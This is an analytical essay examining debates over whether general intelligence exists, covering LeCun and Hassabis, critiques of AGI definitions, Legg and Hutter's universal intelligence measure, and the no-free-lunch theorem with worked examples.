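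Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans adapt very well to the kinds of tasks that mattered in their evolution but cannot become highly skilled at many others. The Moon landing is hard to reconcile with this claim, unless it was mostly due to accumulated culture.

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a human's in being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepted that the part of the brain that controls movement might be unable to adapt to eight arms. But he expected that people at a console would learn to operate an octopus-like robot through deliberate practice, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Chollet's example concerns physical control, whereas the Moon landing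 depended mainly on physical reasoning. Humans could be specialised in moving their own bodies and still be able to reason about almost any machine.

### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for a useful definition of AGI. It must be feasible, meaning it describes something that could exist. It must be consistent, so if it claims to be about generality, it must describe something general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. They conclude that all the well-known definitions fail.

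Goldfeder and colleagues judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They also judge the scale by Morris and colleagues infeasible because it requires high performance across a wide range of tasks rather than the ability to learn them. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it uses an educated adult as the standard for general intelligence, and they deny that human thought is general. Chollet likewise says that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues say OpenAI's definition can't be assessed because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

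Togelius, who had recently written the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, shows in more detail why economic definitions are hard to assess. He starts with the best one he can construct. By this definition, an AGI could do perhaps 90 per cent of economically important tasks, excluding those that involve handling physical objects. It would need only a brief instruction or a single example, and match an average professional on speed, cost and quality.

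Defining AGI by important tasks is difficult because which tasks are important depends on the technology of the day. Highly trained monks copied books by hand before there were printing presses, and people checked spelling before software did. Togelius says that if machines that take over most of the valuable tasks of their time count as AGI, humanity has already reached AGI several times. The definition could use a list of tasks fixed at January 2025, but then the term would mean something else a year later. It could instead cover every task that becomes important in future, but then nobody could check it without waiting decades. Togelius writes that Jesus may have been a capable carpenter, but he could not have known that people would one day need software engineers, or that humans would be able to do the job.

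The version that covers future tasks is close to Yudkowsky's definition, since both require a system to learn unfamiliar fields. Togelius is right that nobody could verify this for every future task, but evaluators could test an AI on a sample of unfamiliar tasks, much as engineers test a new bridge with a few loads. The engineers can use a theory of structures to predict how the bridge will bear other loads. The evaluators' conclusions would be less secure, because nobody has a theory that connects success on one unfamiliar task with success on another.

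The consistency test is less persuasive, because "general" rarely means "universal" in ordinary English. A general practitioner, for example, is not expected to perform brain surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are quibbling over a word. They reply that the word matters because it names the field's ultimate goal, and that belief in human generality has led people to aim at imitating humans, which they consider too narrow a goal. This may be a good reason to choose another word, but it does not show that humans lack a broad ability to learn.

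LeCun himself objects largely to the word. He told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Bensinger's concept of STEM-level AGI would pass the feasibility test, since human scientists exist. Goldfeder and colleagues would presumably call it inconsistent, because it also uses humans as the standard. Its more serious weakness is that nobody can yet assess it.

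### What breadth costs

The argument about specialists also applies to machines, because a system has limited computing power and energy. Spreading these over more tasks leaves less for each, and each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows toward infinity. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same pattern in biology, where a species that can live in many environments is rarely the best adapted to any of them. In machine learning, training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. The argument also has mathematical support from the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem.

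Their favourite example of success is AlphaFold, which was built only for proteins. They doubt that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match the best specialist at either. They accept that methods which need little expert knowledge tend to win as computers get faster. But they argue that even a program that learns about proteins without any help from biologists will do better if it learns only about proteins.

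The strength of this argument depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and learning each one separately takes 10 units of computing. If the tasks are unrelated, a system that learns them all needs 1,000 units. If they share a common part, such as basic physics, that takes 200 units to learn, and each task then takes only 2 more, the system needs 400. Someone who needs only one task should still build a specialist, which takes 10 units instead of 202. But the general system takes less computing for anyone who needs more than 25 tasks, and it can learn another one with 2 more units.

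Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. So the argument from limited resources cannot settle whether the sciences share enough structure for a general scientist to need fewer resources than a collection of specialists, because it already assumes an answer.

Some large models send each query to a different subset of their internal parts. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an admission that specialisation works. It may be, but anyone who uses such a model, or is threatened by it, is dealing with the whole model. A firm that employs chemists, lawyers and programmers can do all three kinds of work even if no single employee can. Internal specialisation would matter more to a developer who wanted to remove one ability, such as weapons chemistry, and keep the rest, because this would be easier if the abilities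 were in separate parts.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They describe this definition as closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call SAI general or to use human performance as the benchmark.

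SAI seems to reintroduce generality under another name. Humans do astrophysics, heart surgery and category theory, so an SAI must be able to learn to do all of them better than people can. It would therefore have the abilities Bensinger requires of a STEM-level AGI, and it would also have to surpass people at poetry and plumbing. In their summary, Goldfeder and colleagues require only "anything important that we can do", which is a smaller range, but they don't define importance or usefulness, so it is unclear how much smaller. Togelius's objection also applies here, because what counts as important changes with technology.

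SAI does differ in how its proponents expect engineers to build it. They doubt that one system could adapt as humans do, and they prefer a hierarchy of different models. An SAI might therefore train a new specialist model for each job, for example when a new disease appears. But some part of the system would have to work out what kind of problem the disease was, decide which data to collect and judge whether the new specialist was any good. If nobody had foreseen the problem, those decisions could not be specified in advance. The part making them would need the breadth that the specialists lacked. It might be a fairly simple learning procedure, but that procedure would then be the common cause of success in many fields.

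LeCun suggests a possible common cause. In the interview with Manyika, he describes science as a search for representations that keep what helps prediction and drop the rest. For example, the apparent backward motion of the planets makes sense once the Earth is pictured as another planet going round the Sun. Similarly, the gas law predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun considers the skill of finding such representations the root of science and, he would argue, of intelligence. Although he and Bensinger disagree about the word "general", his account is very similar to Bensinger's suggestion that scientists in different fields share a set of habits for attending to the right details.

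Measuring SAI by speed raises a further problem. One system might learn chemistry in a day and law in ten, while another learns law in a day and chemistry in ten. The definition does not determine which adapts faster, because that depends on how much weight each subject gets.

### Many abilities and no single ranking

That problem is central to the other main objection. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticise the "linear model", on which AI climbs a single scale from narrow intelligence through the human level to superintelligence. They imagine someone trying to build this scale by dividing thinking into types of task, weighting each type, scoring a system on all of them and combining the results. One version, "Model X", might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be a "Model Y"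 that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

An example with invented scores out of 100 shows how this happens. In each of the last three columns, one task has a weight of 60 per cent and the other two have 20 per cent each.

| System | Predict a protein's shape | Draft a contract | Mend a leaking pipe | Total if proteins count most | Total if contracts count most | Total if pipes count most |
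|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein program | 95 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 19 | 19 |
| Chatbot | 30 | 85 | 10 | 37 | 59 | 29 |
| Human plumber | 0 | 40 | 90 | 26 | 42 | 62 |

Each of the three comes first under one set of weights, and the order when pipes count most is reversed when proteins count most. Equal weights do not solve the problem, because the result still depends on how the list divides abilities into tasks. With equal weights, the plumber is just ahead of the chatbot, by 43 to 42. But if someone lists sales contracts and employment contracts as two tasks, with the same scores for each, the chatbot moves ahead by about 53 to 43, even though nobody's abilities have changed.

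This happens in sport too. Daley Thompson and Jürgen Hingsen shared the decathlon world record on equal points after officials re-examined a photo finish. New scoring tables then gave Thompson the record alone, although neither man's results had changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no natural list of events for testing intelligence, comparable to the ten that athletics officials agree on for the decathlon. Picking out a cup on a cluttered table takes very complex processing, but it is not clear that this ability belongs in the same category as solving word puzzles. Yet a list without vision omits much of what human brains do. People's plans also fail in most places in the universe, including the deep sea and interstellar space, so a list based on ordinary human surroundings favours humans.

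Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and poor at others, with a jagged profile unlike any person's. One silly mistake is therefore weak evidence about a system's wider ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. A machine's high score on an IQ test is also weak evidence, because the link between such tests and wider ability, as far as it exists, holds for humans. None of this makes AI safe, and they cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for an AI to behave just like a human before they worry about superintelligence may be caught off guard.

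Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from many dimensions in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another part of their book's online supplement. They agree that it may be hard to say which of two sisters is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels. But if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, they think it seems silly to call them equal. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose that the margins are equal and the two thousand skills all have the same weight. The first sister then comes out ahead only if her one skill counts for more than two thousand times as much as any of the others. A critic can still question how the skills are counted, since two thousand kinds of contract would not be two thousand independent abilities.

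Yudkowsky gave a cleaner example in his reply to Chollet. He compared a rule that always predicts a 73 per cent chance of heads with Laplace's rule of succession, which learns from what it has seen. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. Suppose we use each rule to guess the more likely side of a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Over a thousand tosses, both rules will be right about 730 times, though Laplace's may lose a guess or two at the start. With a coin that lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the fixed rule is right about 70 times and Laplace's about 930. The fixed rule has the better average score only if almost all the weight is on coins that suit it. Most people would call Laplace's rule more general,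 and they would not need an exact list of coins to justify this.

The argument against a single ranking is strongest when two minds have different strengths, as the plumber and the chatbot do, and much weaker when one is far ahead at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. Humans are also far ahead of chimpanzees, at least in science and engineering. But a jagged AI is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so any claim that AI has reached "human level" depends heavily on how someone weights those tasks.

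### Whether the abilities share a cause

Bensinger's argument about extinction requires that skill in some fields make skill in others more likely, but it does not require a complete ranking of minds. A few critics reject both ideas. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing about the language model GPT-3, called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He found most descriptions of AGI either circular, because "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained, or mystical, because they describe a power to solve any problem.

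Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A clever basketball strategy is stupid if the team is trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expects engineers to keep building better gadgets, but sees no reason the best program for driving a car should also be good at looking after a baby.

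A strategy is only intelligent relative to a goal, but different goals don't necessarily need different mechanisms. Pinker explains "using information" as computing in line with logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. These apply in basketball, medicine and rocketry, so a mechanism that exploited them well could serve many of the intelligences he considers separate. It would still have to learn the facts of each field, and Pinker is right that no physical system could know all of them in advance.

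The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston and to the aether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. In an October 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she wrote that the term refers to nothing real and that "a richer scientific frame" would better explain whatever the term is used to explain. In the announcement of a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor says that leaders should stop asking when AGI will arrive and instead ask which cluster of capabilities people and the planet need. At a Royal Society meeting on the Turing test, she suggested asking what exactly a machine does instead of whether it is intelligent, according to malm's *75 Years of the Turing Test*.

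The history of phlogiston supports Vallor less than it first seems to. Chemists abandoned phlogiston because oxygen explained more, and a list of capabilities would likewise have to explain more than general intelligence does. Yudkowsky wants to explain why humans outdo chimpanzees at so many unrelated things. A list that included language, planning and memory would describe the difference in more detail but would not yet explain why one species has so much of all of them. If Vallor's richer account did explain that, it might well show that several separate changes were responsible, and then "general intelligence" would be a poor name for the cause.

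If the concept of general intelligence were abandoned, the phenomenon it describes would remain, just as things went on burning after chemists abandoned phlogiston. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry in the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Yudkowsky agrees with the critics that no mind can solve every problem, but that does not explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

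He goes further in Arbital's *general intelligence*, where he says the comparison strongly suggests that a species' ability to land probes on Mars goes together with its ability to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But only one species has done either, and a single case can show only that the two abilities are compatible, not that they would also occur together in a machine with a very different design.

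The blog 4gravitons accepts that general intelligence may be a mirage as a scientific goal, but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product, like a word processor. Processing words takes many different abilities, yet everyone knows roughly what a word processor is for, and word processors changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. Likewise, one technology might handle enough mental tasks that employers no longer needed people for them. This argument supports using AGI as an economic term, but it doesn't support predicting that such a machine could master a new science.

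### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, divide the dispute into two camps. Realists hold that a single computational process underlies all intelligence, that scientists can discover it, and that they can rank systems by how close they come to it. Pluralists think there are many such processes, each of which makes sense only in its own environment, and that ranking very different systems is impossible or meaningless.

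Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has gone and in which directions. This would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal would do better to remember landmarks. A realist says that the ant and a human hiker solve the same problem, planning a path, in different ways. A pluralist replies that "planning a path" is a description human observers impose, and that the ant and the hiker are solving different problems.

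Realists and pluralists also interpret AI results differently. When developers enlarge a language model, it often improves at many tasks at once. Realists see this as a sign of one underlying process. Pluralists suspect that the training text contained patterns useful for many tasks, and that the tests measure exactly what developers have been optimising.

Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if pluralists count every mental strategy that suits its surroundings as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist would learn more by asking how efficient or inventive a system is, or how dangerous it is to others. People who study AI risk could then ask about danger directly, but to predict how dangerous an untested system might be, they would still need to know which abilities tend to occur together.

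Few people in this dispute fit neatly into either camp, and Oldenburg and colleagues describe the two positions as ends of a spectrum. Yudkowsky believes that human abilities share some machinery, but his view doesn't require one ideal algorithm. Goldfeder and colleagues call human intelligence a collection of specialised capabilities, yet they propose to measure every machine by how fast it learns. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single ranking of intelligence but apply one definition of it to people, animals and machines. Belief in shared machinery is therefore separate from belief in a single ranking, and an argument against the second may not refute the first.

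### What the critics would accept as evidence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel come closest to saying what evidence would change their minds. They say that a genuine, scientifically measurable phenomenon that underlies performance across a wide variety of domains would partly answer their objections. They also say that a single scale loses much information if the correlations between abilities are weak, so strong correlations across very different kinds of mind ought to count in favour of such a scale. Results from human tests alone would not be enough for them.

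The other critics do not say what would change their minds, so it has to be inferred from their arguments. Goldfeder and colleagues think it highly unlikely that one AI could beat both the best protein specialist and the best laundry specialist. A system that did so on a similar budget, without separate internal parts for the two jobs, would be strong evidence against their case for specialisation. They would still not call it general, because no finite system can do everything, and no experiment could change their minds about that.

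Pinker complains that no logician has ever set out a model of what general intelligence would consist of. He wants a mechanism, described without words like "smarter", that explains how one system can pursue many goals in many environments, and examples of impressive behaviour would not satisfy him. He admits that GPT-3 refuted his intuitions about what networks like it can do, but he did not take that as progress towards AGI.

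For Vallor, the concept would have to explain something that a list of capabilities could not. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly several AI systems learn five sciences and using the results to predict how quickly each would learn a sixth. If a single measure of general ability predicted this better than a detailed list of each system's skills, the concept would be scientifically useful. If the list did better, her comparison with phlogiston would seem apt.

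Togelius wants a definition that people can test now and whose meaning will not change with the job market. He also objects that the term implies that general intelligence is a single quantity and that AGI will arrive as a single event. He wants anyone who believes either claim to argue for it separately. The experiment with six sciences would provide evidence on whether general intelligence is a single quantity, but it could not show that a machine would acquire it all at once.

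A strict pluralist of the kind Oldenburg and colleagues describe would reject the experiment. On that view, two systems that both appear to be learning chemistry may be solving different problems, so comparing how fast they learn is a mistake. No result could then count against the pluralist's position, but the pluralist also can't say how an AI that has mastered five sciences is likely to do with a sixth.

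## Whether a mind can be general without being able to learn everything

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

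Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, "given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He was comparing them to a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

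LeCun also said that people play chess badly because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis agreed that Magnus Carlsen has limited memory and limited time for each move, but said it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

LeCun replied in a 2026 paper written with Goldfeder and colleagues. They deny that humans have either general or universal intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but think it would not matter if brains were. They argue that humans, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". People seem general to themselves, on this view, because they cannot see their own blind spots.

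Both sides accept that no finite mind can learn everything and that humans can learn a great deal. They disagree about whether the second fact justifies the word "general", and about whether to count every function that mathematics allows or only the problems likely to arise in the physical world. LeCun is plainly right if every function counts, but his position is harder to judge if only the physical problems do.

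### A score across every computable world

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter (2007) worked out what it would mean to measure intelligence over an enormous range of problems. They describe an agent that acts repeatedly, each time receiving an observation and a reward from its environment. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

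They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, the rule that produces the observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
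- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. This is known as Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ is the agent's final score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward the same preference. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs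 from 1 to 4, and then 58 when k is 5.

Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards from its past actions and repeats the best action nine times out of ten. They are less sure about people, but suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning programs, because much of the human brain processes information from the human senses. LeCun could cite this to support his view.

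The formula weakens the charge by Goldfeder and colleagues that this definition is infeasible, because an agent can score highly without doing well in every environment. Nobody can build the agent with the highest possible score, which Legg and Hutter call AIXI. Before each action it would consider every environment in E that fitted its experience so far, which no computer could do. Nobody can calculate K exactly either, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

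Another difficulty is that the weights depend on the choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine", because the shortest program for an environment may be longer in one language than in another. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other by using a translator, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. However, a difference of even ten bits in K changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

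Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of language can distort an agent's score. Suppose an agent's first action brings either the maximum reward for ever or nothing for ever. In some languages, this environment has such a short description that it carries 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that makes the right choice will then score more than 0.999, and one that makes the wrong choice will score less than 0.001, whatever else either can do. By similar methods, Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a language that puts it close to the top. There is also a language that puts a given version of AIXI close to zero. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

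They regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which languages are natural. This problem is much less serious for pure prediction, where a bad choice of language causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. A predictor finds out what happened whether or not it was right, but an agent that wrongly believes an action would be disastrous may never try it and discover the mistake. A general predictor is therefore easier to define than a general agent.

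Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects more broadly that it is pointless to score a program alone, because its success also depends on the hardware and body through which it acts and on whoever judges the result. He would call one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it cannot rank a plumber and a chatbot, since each can do something the other can't.

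Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A learner needs some preference of this kind, though, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that treats all possible environments as equally likely can't predict unseen cases better than chance.

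### No free lunch with three inputs

David Wolpert proved a version of the theorem in 1996, and a small example illustrates it. Suppose a hidden function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. A learner sees the values for A and B and has to guess the value for C.

| A | B | C | Weight if all functions count equally | Weight if simple functions count more |
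|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose that A and B both turn out to be 0. Only the first two rows fit, and C is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other, so either guess about C is right for one of the two functions. The same is true for any other values of A and B, because they always leave two rows that differ only at C. If all eight functions are equally likely, then no method of learning can predict C better than a coin toss.

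More data would not help. If the learner has seen 20 of 30 inputs, 1,024 functions fit the data. For any input it has not seen, 512 of them give 0 and 512 give 1, even if all 20 answers so far have been 0.

Now suppose simple functions are more likely, as in the last column. The two constant functions, which give the same answer to every input, have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. If A and B are both 0, the functions that fit have weights of 1/4 and 1/12, which add up to 1/3. The chance that C is also 0 is therefore (1/4) ÷ (1/3), or 3/4. The learner can now predict C better than a coin toss would, without being told which function it faces.

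Suppose a learner expects the same answer again whenever A and B agree, and guesses at random when they differ. With the weights in the last column, A and B agree two-thirds of the time, and the learner is then right three times out of four. Overall it is right 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of the time. If all eight functions are equally likely, it is right half the time, like every other learner. If constant functions never occur and the other six are equally likely, it is right only a third of the time. Its preference for simple functions helps when they are more likely than the others, makes no difference when all functions are equally likely, and does harm only when simple functions are less likely.

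### Why a regular world favours general learners

François Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly design better and better successors. He wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that "we know this for a fact" because no algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded that citing this "trivial" theorem to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

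In the reply published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the average includes a vast number of worlds unlike ours. A learner that considered every sequence of coin tosses equally likely would still expect heads and tails with equal probability after seeing a thousand heads in a row. People can work on the Moon, despite the lack of air, because it has a lot in common with the Earth, including the charge of an electron. Yudkowsky agreed that human intelligence would be useless in a universe where each measurement of that charge was unrelated to the one before. Legg and Hutter had answered the theorem in much the same way ten years earlier, saying that it does not apply to their measure because they do not weight all environments equally.

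Chollet also argued that a problem-solving algorithm only makes sense in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky replied that some problems are much broader than others. Laplace's rule, for example, estimates how often a coin lands heads. If the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule gives only the estimate that a third of them are heads. The best guess from that estimate is always tails, which would be right about 200 times in 300. A person would soon spot the pattern and guess nearly all of the remaining tosses correctly, because the person is solving the broader problem of finding whatever simple process produces the sequence. In theory, Solomonoff induction would be more general still, because it covers every sequence that a program can generate and gives more weight to those with short programs. Like AIXI, however, it requires an impossible amount of computing.

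All this depends on whether the problems people care about are regular. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) looked for evidence that they are. One sign of regularity is that a computer can compress the data into a shorter description. This is rare in random data, where at most about one string in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself.

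Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks to predict labels, such as the kind of object in a picture, for the items in various tables and image collections. They then counted the bits needed to store a compressed network and the information required to correct its mistakes. For the images and most of the tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly. This would almost never happen with random labels, so real labels are far more regular than the ones the theorem averages over.

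They then gave networks designed for images unrelated data, such as records of airline delays, arranging the entries in each row of a table as if they were pixels. The arrangement had no spatial meaning, but the networks still learned to make good predictions about rows they had not seen. Goldblum and colleagues explain this by a general preference for simple patterns. They found a similar preference in the language model GPT-3, which was much more likely to produce number sequences that followed simple rules, and even in untrained language models.

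These results are good evidence that photographs and airline delays have enough in common for one method of learning to work on both. They are weaker evidence for a general mind, because Goldblum and colleagues trained the image networks afresh on each dataset. People also tend to collect data where they expect a pattern, so published datasets may be more regular than the world as a whole. And predicting a label requires much less than planning a flight to the Moon, where someone must first work out what to predict.

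A simple rule can also be impossible to discover in practice. A good cipher is a short program, but without the key, no known learning method can predict its output noticeably better than chance. If nature worked like a cipher, a finite mind might never discover its laws, even if they fit on one page. Anyone arguing from regularity therefore has to show that the world's patterns are discoverable as well as simple.

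LeCun gives one of the better reasons to think that a mind with limited memory can learn many things about the physical world. In a conversation with Manyika (LeCun and Manyika), he observes that quantum field theory could in principle describe the two of them talking. This would require measuring everything in the room and an absurd amount of computing, so people use psychology instead. Scientists likewise work at the level of atoms, cells, organisms or societies, so a mind with limited memory can learn something useful about a cell without following every particle in it.

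If the skill of choosing the right level is much the same in every science, then general learners have an advantage in the physical world. LeCun's account makes this plausible, but he also notes that the AI models that work well for proteins are specialised, and he only hopes for more generic scientific models.

### What the theorem leaves open

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that beats all others when every possible function counts equally, so every successful learner must favour some possibilities over others before it sees any data. Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude that an algorithm wins by fitting its target problem. This is true, but the target can be very broad. The assumption that nature's laws are the same today as they were yesterday suits chemistry, geology and rocketry equally well. The theorem doesn't establish whether more detailed assumptions that help in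 one science also help in the others, because that depends on the sciences.

A sensible learner may also fail in particular cases. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes, but the stranger has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but nobody would call that player more intelligent.

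The "tiny sliver" argument is correct as arithmetic. Suppose a problem has 300 features, each either present or absent. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An arbitrary function could give a different, unrelated answer for each combination, and nothing made of atoms could store them all. Humans can therefore learn almost none of the functions on 300 features.

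The fraction of all possible functions that humans can learn is practically zero, but the same is true of a chimpanzee, Deep Blue and any superintelligence that anyone could build. The fraction therefore cannot distinguish a general mind from a narrow one. Nearly all the functions that humans miss are patternless lists of answers, with nothing to understand. LeCun's claim would be more interesting if humans also missed most of the functions that have a pattern and make a difference to something in the physical world, but the number of possible functions is no evidence of whether they do.

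Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the limits that make learning difficult. A Turing machine can run any program, but somebody has to find the right one first. Checking all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits as possible programs, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years.

Taken literally, the claim that one system could learn anything computable is false, even with unlimited time and memory. Given any program that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a computer can generate a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program gets every digit of this sequence wrong. So for every predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that it never learns. This is not a problem for scientists, because natural processes are not designed to contradict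 their predictions. For the same reason, neither this result nor the no-free-lunch theorem refutes the claim that people are broadly capable in the actual world.

Hassabis's argument is stronger when he talks about science and aeroplanes. People developed both with limited memory and in limited time, although they also had the help of accumulated culture.

### Which problems each side has to name

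As stated, the claims that humans cannot learn everything and that they could learn anything with enough time are both unfalsifiable. Nothing humans learn could refute the first, and defenders of the second can always respond to a failure by asking for more time.

LeCun and his co-authors would need to name problems that have a discoverable pattern and matter in the physical world, but that humans cannot learn to solve. Besides chess, they mention echolocation, in which animals such as bats use echoes to find their way. Humans are poor at this with their own ears, but they have worked out how echoes behave and built sonar. Whether sonar counts as a success depends on whether people may use tools. If any tool is allowed, someone with a chess program can beat Carlsen, which shows little about the person. A fair rule might allow only tools that the learner could design.

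If evolution specialised human learning, as Goldfeder and colleagues claim, human performance should fall as tasks become less like those our ancestors faced. Researchers could test this if the critics specified beforehand how to measure how similar tasks are and what counts as doing well.

To make their claim testable, those who believe in general intelligence would have to state a range of problems, a limit on time and experiments, and a standard of success. For instance, they might claim that able people can learn to predict any physical system whose rule fits on a page of mathematics, given a year and a thousand experiments. This claim is false, since people could not learn to predict a machine that ran a good cipher. Believers could exclude systems that scramble information in this way, but they would have to do so in advance. If they excluded each system only after people had failed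 to predict it, the claim would be impossible to refute.

Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws would provide a better test than existing sciences, because a learner could not have read about them. Researchers could create these worlds by combining unusual laws at random, such as forces that grow with distance or objects that attract each other only while moving. They could give people and AI systems the same number of experiments in each world and measure how well they predicted what happened next. If humans are specialists in the way LeCun describes, they should do well only in worlds that closely resemble ours. If they are general in Hassabis's sense, they should do reasonably well in most of the worlds whose laws are simple enough to discover with that many experiments.

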